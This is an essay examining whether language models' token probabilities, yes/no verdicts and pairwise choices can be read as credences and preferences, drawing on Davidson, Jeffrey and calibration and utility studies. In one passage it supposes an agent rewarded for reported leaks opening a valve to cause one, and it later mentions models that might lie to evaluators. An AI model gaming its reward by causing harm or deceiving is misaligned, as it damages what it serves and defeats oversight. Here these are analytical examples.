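| A leak | "The boiler is sound." | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| No leak | "The boiler is leaking." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No leak | "The boiler is sound." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three reward schemes produce the same model. In every column, the accurate reply earns one point more than the inaccurate one, so the owner's horror of leaks and the plumber's fondness for them don't affect what the model learns. Nobody could tell from the trained model's likelihoods which scheme was used. The model learns to *say* that there is a leak when the log shows one, which is compatible with wanting a leak, dreading one, or having no attitude to leaks at all.

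### Approval and correctness

The basis for the reward affects how closely the model's statements follow the truth. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training on human feedback from training on "verifiable rewards", which developers use mainly to improve reasoning.

Truth affects a model trained on human feedback only through what raters believe and like, much as it affects a base model only through what writers believe. Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers may want a model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Raters can discourage the misconception if they recognise it, but raters who share it will reward it.

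With verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer. In the basic version, which *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To the extent that the reference answers are right, this rewards true answers, whether or not anyone would want them to be true. For example, a model that states an earthquake's death toll correctly gets the same reward whether the toll is high or low.

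If developers could check every sentence and rewarded each truth with 1 and each falsehood with 0, the recovered rewards would pass Davidson's test for "not both". All tautologies would rank at the top, level with every other truth, and no sentence would fall on the same side of the tautologies as its negation. The probability formula would give a credence of 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. The interpreter would conclude that the speaker knows everything and regards any change in the facts as bad news. She would be right about which sentences are true, but the apparent desires would come entirely from the scoring.

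The fit no longer holds when the model has to guess, because the expected reward for a sentence is then the model's credence that it is true, and a ranking by credence fails Davidson's test.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages of training contribute to false statements. For base models, they relate generating a text to classifying a text as valid or not.

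They divide the plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$, and build a classifier from the model's own likelihoods. It labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid texts, and the other half are errors picked at random. They then prove that

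$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own texts that lie above the threshold and the share of training texts that do. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small.

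The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make:

- If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only half of 1/|*E*| of the test.
- If it rejects valid texts, some of the training distribution lies below the threshold. When δ is small, about as much of the model's own output lies there too. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, so the rest must be errors.

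Birthdays are a good example, because 364 dates are wrong for each person and no pattern reveals the right one. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in its training data appear only once.

The theorem uses likelihood to test validity, but somebody has to decide what counts as valid. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no semantic notion of truth, because it defines a "fact" as a statement that the source documents could contain.

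Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. If a model's best guess at a birthday has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best choice. They argue that this affects models because developers use test scores to guide development. A training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive directly.

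Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the model loses 3 points for a mistake, so the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and "I don't know" is better. The chance of being right is still 30 per cent, and only the penalty has changed. As with the man and his umbrella, the choice alone doesn't reveal the belief, because a confident reply could show that the model has good evidence or only that there is no penalty for mistakes.

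A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a mistake rose, but not nearly often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

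### What happens to the probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

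Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a base model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions of the text, so training should remove the mismatch. They expect this to happen only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On simpler problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but they didn't give it often enough for their confidence to match that accuracy.

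Training on rewards has no such corrective. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A calibrated reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, and the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\,\exp\left(\frac{0.6-0.4}{\beta}\right)$$

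The probability of A rises to 0.69 when β is 0.5, to 0.92 when β is 0.1, and to more than 0.9999 when β is 0.02, though A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. With a weak penalty, the model therefore behaves like the predictor who always calls the more likely side of the coin.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this effect when they trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a 2024 competition, even though the model had become more accurate. Without a penalty, any division of probability among correct replies earns the full reward, so they go too far in stating that the best policy must give all its probability to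 a single correct reply. With the penalty, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct reply by the same factor, so these replies keep their order from the reference model.

Not all post-training has this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained only on example replies was better calibrated than the one that also went through direct preference optimisation. Developers can also reward calibration itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward of $z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the chance that the answer is right. This reward improves the stated confidence, but it doesn't make the likelihood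 of the answer a credence. Ma and colleagues found that a reward that combines correctness and calibration in this way improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

Wagner and Abend think it is a "category error" to call the overconfidence a failure of calibration, since a model that aims to give the best answer should put all its probability on that answer. This seems right for models trained on rewards. But base models are a problem for any general claim that answer probabilities don't show how likely an answer is to be right. A plausible explanation is that people who write down questions with answers usually know the answers. A base model that gives an answer a 70 per cent probability of being what such a writer put down therefore also gives it about a 70 per cent probability of being true. Training on rewards removes this link because the model no longer predicts what someone who knows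 the answer would write.

### Is a disposition to speak already a preference?

One could object that the line between saying and wanting is too sharp. Decision theorists infer preferences from choices, and a model that reliably gives one reply rather than another has, in some sense, made a choice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein investigate whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at their internal representations and dispositions to act. Wagner and Abend cite Li and others (2024), who argue that training on human feedback turns models of the world into agents.

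Jeffrey's theory allows this view because it treats acts as propositions. A speaker can make the sentence "I say that the boiler is leaking" true. If we use the trained model's probabilities as credences about what it will say, and the rewards as desirabilities, the desirability axiom holds for such sentences. In the boiler example, the two replies have relative probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and rewards of 1 and 0.2, so saying one or the other has a desirability of 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72. Perfect reward training would therefore produce something with the form of a preference, but only among sentences that begin "I say that".

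Davidson's interpreter could learn from this which sentences the model tends to produce, and when, but not what they mean. Not saying that the boiler is leaking is different from saying that it isn't leaking. The "not" in the model's reply therefore needn't affect the ranking as negation should, and the test can't pick out "not both".

The objection is stronger for models that act over many steps. The argument about the owner and the plumber assumed that a reply can't affect whether there is a leak. Suppose the model can also open valves, and developers reward it for everything that happens over a day. The owner's and the plumber's feelings about leaks then no longer cancel out, because the model's actions affect which pressure logs it sees later. If developers gave a point for every correctly reported leak and nothing for a correct all-clear, the highest-scoring policy would be to open a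 valve and report the resulting leak. A model trained this way might come to act as if it wanted leaks. The evidence would be that it caused them by whatever means it had, including means it had never used in training. The likelihood of "The boiler is leaking" still wouldn't show this, since an honest inspector would say the same. One could instead ask the model whether it would rather have a leak or a sound boiler, but training may have rewarded its answer to that too.

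## Does asking whether a sentence is true turn likelihood into belief?

A model that has read a boiler's pressure log may never mention a leak, just as a person may not say something they believe. But a researcher can use a verdict prompt to ask the model whether a given sentence is true. Researchers often treat the probability of the answer "yes" as the model's degree of belief in the sentence. That probability is still an utterance likelihood, but the utterance is now a judgement on the sentence rather than the sentence itself.

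### Three numbers for one sentence

Suppose a model has read the pressure log, and a researcher wants to know where it stands on "The boiler is leaking." She could take any of these measurements (the numbers are invented):

| Measurement | Text that follows the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | "The inspector wrote:" | −4, a probability of 0.018 |
| Verdict | "Is it the case that the boiler is leaking?" | "Yes" 0.30, "No" 0.10, other replies 0.60 |
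| Stated percentage | "How likely is it, in per cent, that the boiler is leaking?" | "80" |

Asking the model whether a sentence is true, instead of scoring the sentence as its reply, removes several problems. The researcher scores the string "yes" whether the question is about a leak or a forty-word disjunction, so sentences are no longer penalized for being long or containing rare words. The number of other ways to report a leak also stops mattering. And because the question raises the subject, a reply is appropriate even when the fact is too obvious to mention unprompted, like the colour of a ripe banana.

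The proof that log-probabilities can't be credences no longer applies either. It relied on all sentences being alternatives for the same place in a text, but each verdict prompt is a separate context. A model could give "yes" a probability of 1 after every tautology and 0.5 after every sentence predicting how a fair coin will land. Experiments are needed to show whether real models come close to this.

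Davidson's interpreter couldn't use verdict prompts, because she would already have to know how to ask for a verdict in the model's language and which word means "yes". Even perfect verdicts would give her only credences, and a ranking by credence fails his test for "not both". Verdict prompts therefore suit researchers who share a language with the model and want to know what it believes.

### How much "yes" is enough?

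Hofweber and colleagues turn verdicts into credences by comparing "yes" with "no" and ignoring everything else:

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

For the boiler this gives 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The probability of "yes" alone is 0.30, which would suggest that the model considers a leak unlikely, although "yes" is three times as probable as "no".

They regard this formula as an approximation. In the full version, the numerator is the total probability of every reply that assents, including replies of several words, and the denominator adds the total for every reply that dissents. Suppose that the replies to the boiler question divide like this:

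| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| Other assent, such as "Indeed" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| Other dissent, such as "Not at all" | 0.08 |
| "Probably" | 0.25 |
| Anything else, such as "Ask a plumber" | 0.15 |

Assent now has 0.42 and dissent 0.18, so the credence is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that express a degree of confidence, such as "probably", because they want to be able to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same series of formulas and reject the last one because it leaves out these replies. They argue that it makes sense to ignore a reply like "triangle", but that "probably" expresses an attitude to the sentence just as "yes" does. Yet there is no obvious way to include it. The credence in the boiler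 sentence rises to 0.79 if "probably" counts as full assent and falls to 0.64 if it counts as half assent and half dissent, and the model's probabilities don't determine which is right.

A researcher can avoid most of this by asking for a one-word answer. When Li and colleagues did so with Qwen3.8-27B, "yes" and "no" together typically received about 97 per cent of the probability. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to add such instructions because they want a definition that works for any model and any text.

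Keeling and Street also point out that the probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. In the yes-or-no version of the formula, the logarithm of the odds is divided by the temperature. The boiler's 0.75 becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2, although the user has changed only this setting. Keeling and Street suggest using 1, the usual value in training. Changing the temperature doesn't affect how this version of the formula ranks sentences, because it never changes which of two odds is greater.

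Training on rewards creates a more serious difficulty. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the firmer the belief, the more probable "yes" will be. But rewards for correct answers push the probability of the likelier answer far above its chance of being right, including when the answer is a verdict on whether a sentence is true. With a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, a credence of 0.6 can turn into a "yes" probability of 0.92, and a credence of 0.7 into 0.99. The sentences stay in the same order, but the probabilities are far more extreme than the credences. With no penalty, the best policy is to answer "yes" to every sentence with a credence above one half, so even the order is lost.

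This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues because they think that only some post-trained models have beliefs. They argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas the internal states of an ordinary base model are defective only if they make its text predictions worse. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states. So the training that is supposed to give a model beliefs may also distort the measure of how strong those beliefs are.

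### Early tests

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave base models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". Half of the proposed answers were correct, and the rest were wrong options from the same multiple-choice questions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated but overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

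The models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was usually close to one half and poorly calibrated. It became more informative when the prompt also showed several of the model's other answers to the same question, and better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. A model trained on human feedback at first looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. This suggests that Keeling and Street's temperature of 1 may be the natural choice but not the one that gives the most accurate credences.

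These results show that a verdict can carry a good deal of information about truth, but it may not express the model's own view. Kadavath and colleagues describe the question as whether an answer is correct by the standards people accept, so a model could do well on it by predicting which answers people would mark as right.

A poor verdict is hard to interpret too, as Hu and Levy (2023) showed with questions about grammar and plausibility in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For example, a researcher can read the probabilities a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy compared direct measurements with three kinds of prompt on six models, the largest from the GPT-3.5 family. In one task, the prompt asked whether a sentence such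 as "Every child have studied" was good English, while the direct method compared its probability with that of "Every child has studied".

The direct method nearly always did best. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the prompted results agreed with the direct ones. Models that performed above chance also did better when given both sentences together than when asked for a "yes" or "no" about one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

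They also state that a model that did the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities when prompted as when measured directly. Wagner and Abend object that the two shouldn't be expected to match. The direct probability of "are" should reflect how often writers continue with that word. But if a prompt asks for the most likely word, and "are" is the most common continuation in the model's data, a model that answers perfectly should give "are" a probability close to 1.

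Wagner and Abend are right about the size of the probabilities, which explains why the two measures should correlate imperfectly even in an excellent model. But they go too far in treating the whole gap in performance as a difference between tasks. In the tests of grammar, a model was correct if the right answer had the higher probability, so a model that answered perfectly would always pass, however extreme its probabilities. The lower scores therefore show that these models, which are now old, had trouble with the questions. We can't infer that direct measurements are also better for truth, because Hu and Levy's sentence pairs differed in very little except grammar or a final word, whereas two claims about the world usually differ in much else that affects their likelihood.

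### "Yes" is also something to say

People sometimes say "yes" to be polite, to end a conversation, or because it is their line in a play. A model's "yes" may likewise be probable because training favoured agreeable replies, because the wording of the question suggests it, or because the prompt has assigned the model a role. If so, asking for a verdict only replaces one utterance with a shorter one, whose probability may still reflect what is likely to be said rather than what the model believes.

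How much damage this does depends on the cause, which may be agreeableness. Suppose a model's credence that there is a leak is 0.6, but its habit of agreeing multiplies the odds of "yes" by four, whatever the question.

| Is it the case that … | Odds of "yes" from credence alone | Odds with the habit | Credence from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… the boiler is leaking?" | 1.50 | 6.00 | 0.86 |
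| "… the boiler is not leaking?" | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.73 |

The two results add up to about 1.58, which reveals the habit. The researcher can remove it by dividing 6.00 by 2.67, which cancels the factor of four and gives 2.25, and then taking the square root. The result is 1.5, the odds for a credence of 0.6. If she only wants to rank sentences, she doesn't need to remove the habit, because it doesn't change the order if it is equally strong for every question.

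A role is harder to detect. A model playing a believer in a flat Earth might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether the Earth is flat and 0.05 when asked whether it isn't. These probabilities add up to 1, as a sincere believer's would. To expose the role, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the answers change too, or find a decision that the model makes as if the Earth were round.

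Several kinds of evidence could answer the objection. The model's verdicts on a sentence and its negation should be consistent, and they should change little when the question is reworded or when the questioner seems to hope for a different answer. The verdicts should also agree with what the model does when it matters whether the sentence is true.

### Do the verdicts fit together?

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model's credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to one. They treat this as a norm of rationality rather than part of their definition of credence, so a model that violates it still has credences, but irrational ones. They base the norm on an argument by James Joyce about accuracy.

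Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items with three possible labels each and found that the sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.29 on average. In one set, the labels stated whether a text entailed a claim, contradicted it, or did neither. For the label "entailment", the yes-or-no formula gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". The inaccuracy of a model with exactly these two credences can be measured by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. Raising both credences by the same amount until they add up to one gives 0.345 and 0.655.

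| If the label is … | Inaccuracy of 0.11 and 0.42 | Inaccuracy of 0.345 and 0.655 |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| something else | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the label turns out to be. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, but a base model that aims only to predict contradictory texts does not.

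A failed negation test could mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the formula doesn't measure them. Li and colleagues' results point at least partly to the formula. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen3.8-27B favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. When they asked the same model to state probabilities instead, the average miss fell to 0.12. The errors also mostly went the other way, with the model favouring "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in only 10. Unless asking for a number changed what the model believed, at least one of these methods gives the wrong credences.

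The strength of the tendency to answer "no" also depends on the question, so a fixed correction can't cancel it out. The tendency was strong for "entailment" and much weaker for "contradiction". A fixed bias would produce the same discrepancy in log-odds everywhere, but the discrepancy was largest when the model was most confident about the original statement. Replacing "not entailment" with "either neutral or contradiction" made "yes" even less probable on average, so the word "not" was not the main cause. Because the tendency varies, it can change the ranking of sentences as well as their scores.

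Stated probabilities are coarse. Seventy per cent of the model's answers were either 0.05 or 0.95, so many sentences tie and can't be ranked against each other. Keeling and Street add that a stated number is a random draw. A model that writes "80" could have written "70" on another occasion, so a single report may not equal its credence.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that different measures of confidence also respond differently to evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Confidence in the answer rose slightly when measured by token probability or repeated sampling, but the percentage the models stated didn't change significantly. GPT-4o was also overconfident on a set of mathematics problems without any supporting explanation, stating an average confidence of 92 per cent but answering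 only 24 per cent correctly.

Training and scale seem to help with coherence. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system whose developer trained it to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by only 0.06. They also cite a 2026 comparison with human judges by Imannezhad and colleagues, in which GPT-5 satisfied this negation rule almost perfectly. But a system that does well on negation can still violate other probability rules. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and its probability for "either of these two" was typically well below the sum of its probabilities for each, so an interpreter who used the rule for disjunctions would still get wrong answers.

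Much less is known about the effect of rewording a question. Keeling and Street observe that a model can give "yes" a different probability when a question begins with "Is it true that" instead of "Did", though both versions ask the same thing. Any formula based on one wording favors that wording for no good reason. Li and colleagues used a single wording for each kind of question, and they acknowledge that some apparent failures of logic may be sensitivity to wording. One earlier check of Jev found that adding a negation disturbed its answers no more than a paraphrase did.

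### Do the verdicts agree with decisions?

The best evidence on this comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief about a question, one number should be enough to predict its replies to many prompts about that question. They tested nine models in three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

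Each setting had 500 cases, and for every case they asked a model 16 questions. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, for instance, and the other 12 specified what was at stake in one of three ways:

- Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
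- Screen or not, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

All three require a credence above 0.2. With a credence of *q*, the bet gains 4*q* points and loses 1 − *q* on average, so it is worth taking if *q* is above 0.2. The expected penalties for the two kinds of mistake are also equal at 0.2. Smolin and Wilder also used stakes that set the threshold at 0.33, 0.10 and 0.05. This is Ramsey's method with a subject who understands the wagers. Because the researcher sets the values, she can learn about the belief from the choice.

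They then looked for a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case that would account for all the replies. For a decision *j*, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act}_j)}{1 - P(\text{act}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

so a higher *z* always makes the action more likely, while α and β (here just the slope for that prompt) allow each prompt its own threshold and sharpness. To test the model, they estimated *z* for new cases from the three probability questions and predicted the decisions, and then did the reverse.

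These predictions ranked about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly for the most capable models, whereas guessing would get half right. They stayed accurate for a way of describing the stakes, or a whole setting, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as the full set of replies. For the best models, it accounted for over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive value, counting only the improvement over chance. For example, if chance is 50 per cent, and the inferred belief ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly and the stated probability 87 per cent, the share would be 37/40, or about 93 per cent. This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for the probability outright. It does not directly support Hofweber and colleagues' formula, because Smolin and Wilder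 used numbers the models wrote after some reasoning, not the token probability of "yes".

Weaker models' decisions depended a lot on how the question described the stakes. These models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Such differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show, and its thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

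Smolin and Wilder's tests make one version of the objection that "yes" is only an utterance much less plausible. If a model's replies depended both on its estimate of the truth and on a tendency to please that varied from case to case, two numbers per case should predict the replies better than one. They found almost no improvement. (The test would miss a fixed tendency to say "yes" to a particular prompt, because α would absorb it.) They also checked whether decisions drew on information that the inferred belief left out. If so, a decision to screen would still help to predict who had the disease once *z* was known. In the most capable models, it hardly helped.

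A model playing a role would pass all these tests, though, if it stayed in character, because its answers would be consistent and its bets would match them. The decisions were also only text, since no patient got a test and the models won and lost no points. In Werewolf, the researchers always gave the model the view of a player who wasn't a werewolf, so it had little reason to hide its suspicions. This matters because Hofweber and colleagues say that their account covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that can lie. Consistency across 16 questions is good evidence of belief in a model with no motive to mislead, but such a motive would make it much weaker evidence.

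The belief may also be short-lived. In an experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The reported probabilities usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. So a researcher who asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another may find a mismatch even if each conversation is coherent.

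When a prompt doesn't specify the stakes, the probability at which a model recommends acting suggests how it weighs the possible errors. A model that recommends screening whenever its credence that the patient has the disease exceeds 0.2 is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless test. That threshold could be early evidence of what the model wants, or it could come from medical advice in its training data.

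## Does asking which sentence the model would rather have true supply Davidson's data?

The threshold at which a model recommends screening a patient is only indirect evidence of what the model wants. A choice prompt is more direct because it describes two states of affairs and asks the model which it would prefer. For example, a researcher can ask a model to choose between "Malaria has been eradicated" and "My luggage is lost" without waiting for an occasion when it would say either. Choice prompts therefore come closest to Davidson's evidence, which is about which sentences a speaker would rather have true.

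The researcher still records an utterance likelihood, since she counts how often the model replies "A" and how often "B". But, as with a verdict prompt, a sentence is no longer ranked lower because of its length or wording.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They gave 23 post-trained models two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which ones to ask about, repeatedly selecting pairs that looked close in value and whose members it had seldom compared.

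Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that the value a model attaches to an outcome varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

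Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

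Some of this coherence probably comes from the choice of outcomes. Three items picked at random from a list that includes asteroid strikes and kayaks often differ so much in desirability that even a careless chooser would rank them consistently.

### Option order, wording and forced choice

When models have no clear preference, they often pick the same letter whichever order the options are in. GPT-4o tended to pick "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and average over both orders so that each outcome gets 50 per cent. Their fitted utilities predicted new choices better when they did this, which supports the interpretation. But a model with a slight preference and a stronger bias towards one letter would give the same answers, so averaging can hide small differences.

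They also tested whether wording matters by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options, or placing the questions after a long programming task. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated under each of these changes.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they gave five leading models a survey about values. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the standard deviation between people from different countries.

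They also re-examined the result in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when they asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose that for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy reflects how the question is asked more than any stable preference. Their study isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates. The neutral answer also isn't clearly more sincere, since training may have rewarded GPT-4o for saying that all lives are equal. But the result exposes a problem with forced choice. If a model breaks ties the same way every time, a researcher can't distinguish a tie from a preference, and Davidson's method depends heavily on ties.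 *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly avoids questions with only two permitted answers because they make responses very sensitive to framing.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences among countries shift with the deployment context, which is the job or situation the prompt describes. An interpreter who pooled answers from several contexts might therefore not be studying one speaker at one time.

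Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested closer choices. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. A ladder about free speech might run from a country that tolerates private grumbling to one that protects every newspaper. They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better step over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse step over that alternative.

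On average, the 16 model configurations kept all seven steps in order in 59.5 per cent of these comparisons, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. But when both options came from the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. So a model could prefer step five to step four and still choose step four more often against the same alternative.

Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest score reflects some order. But a model also passes if its win rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, and its average win rate was nearly flat from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its passes may only show that the step made no difference.

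Coherence didn't rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4. Post-training seems to have mattered much more. The base model of GLM-4.5, whose choices Ajayi and colleagues read from log-probabilities, scored lowest. A post-trained version, answering without reasoning, scored 79.5 per cent.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) seems to point the other way. When outcomes differed only in how many people or animals the model would save, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. The two results are compatible, because numbers are easy to compare and a fit to thousands of choices smooths out individual reversals. (The main subject of that work is a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour.)

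### What Davidson's interpreter would still lack

Even perfectly coherent choices would not quite be Davidson's data, because choice prompts, like verdict prompts, require an experimenter who can already read the model's language. One could tell Davidson's interpreter that "A" means the model would rather have the first sentence true, while she treats the sentences themselves as meaningless strings. This would assume the step from behaviour to preference, but one could still test the rest of his procedure.

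Davidson's interpreter would then need compound sentences. The example outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are all simple sentences, and none is the negation of another. The closest to a disjunction is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which is true if any of several candidates wins. By Jeffrey's desirability axiom, its utility should be the average of the utilities of each candidate's winning, weighted by their chances. Mazeika and colleagues found this to be roughly true, with a smaller mismatch for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.68). This is encouraging, but the sentence contains no "or", and the calculation requires the candidates' chances, which the interpreter is trying to find out.

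The closest thing to a tautology in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* is "no change", whose utility the paper sets at zero in every context. But "no change" makes a claim about the future. It would be bad news for someone who expects a pay rise, but that person would learn nothing from a tautology such as "I get a pay rise or I don't".

It is also unclear what a model's stated preferences measure. In Jeffrey's theory, anything the speaker is already certain of ranks level with the tautologies. A model that is certain smallpox was eradicated decades ago should therefore rank "Smallpox has been eradicated" well below "Malaria has been eradicated". A model that instead ranks the sentences by importance would put both near the top.

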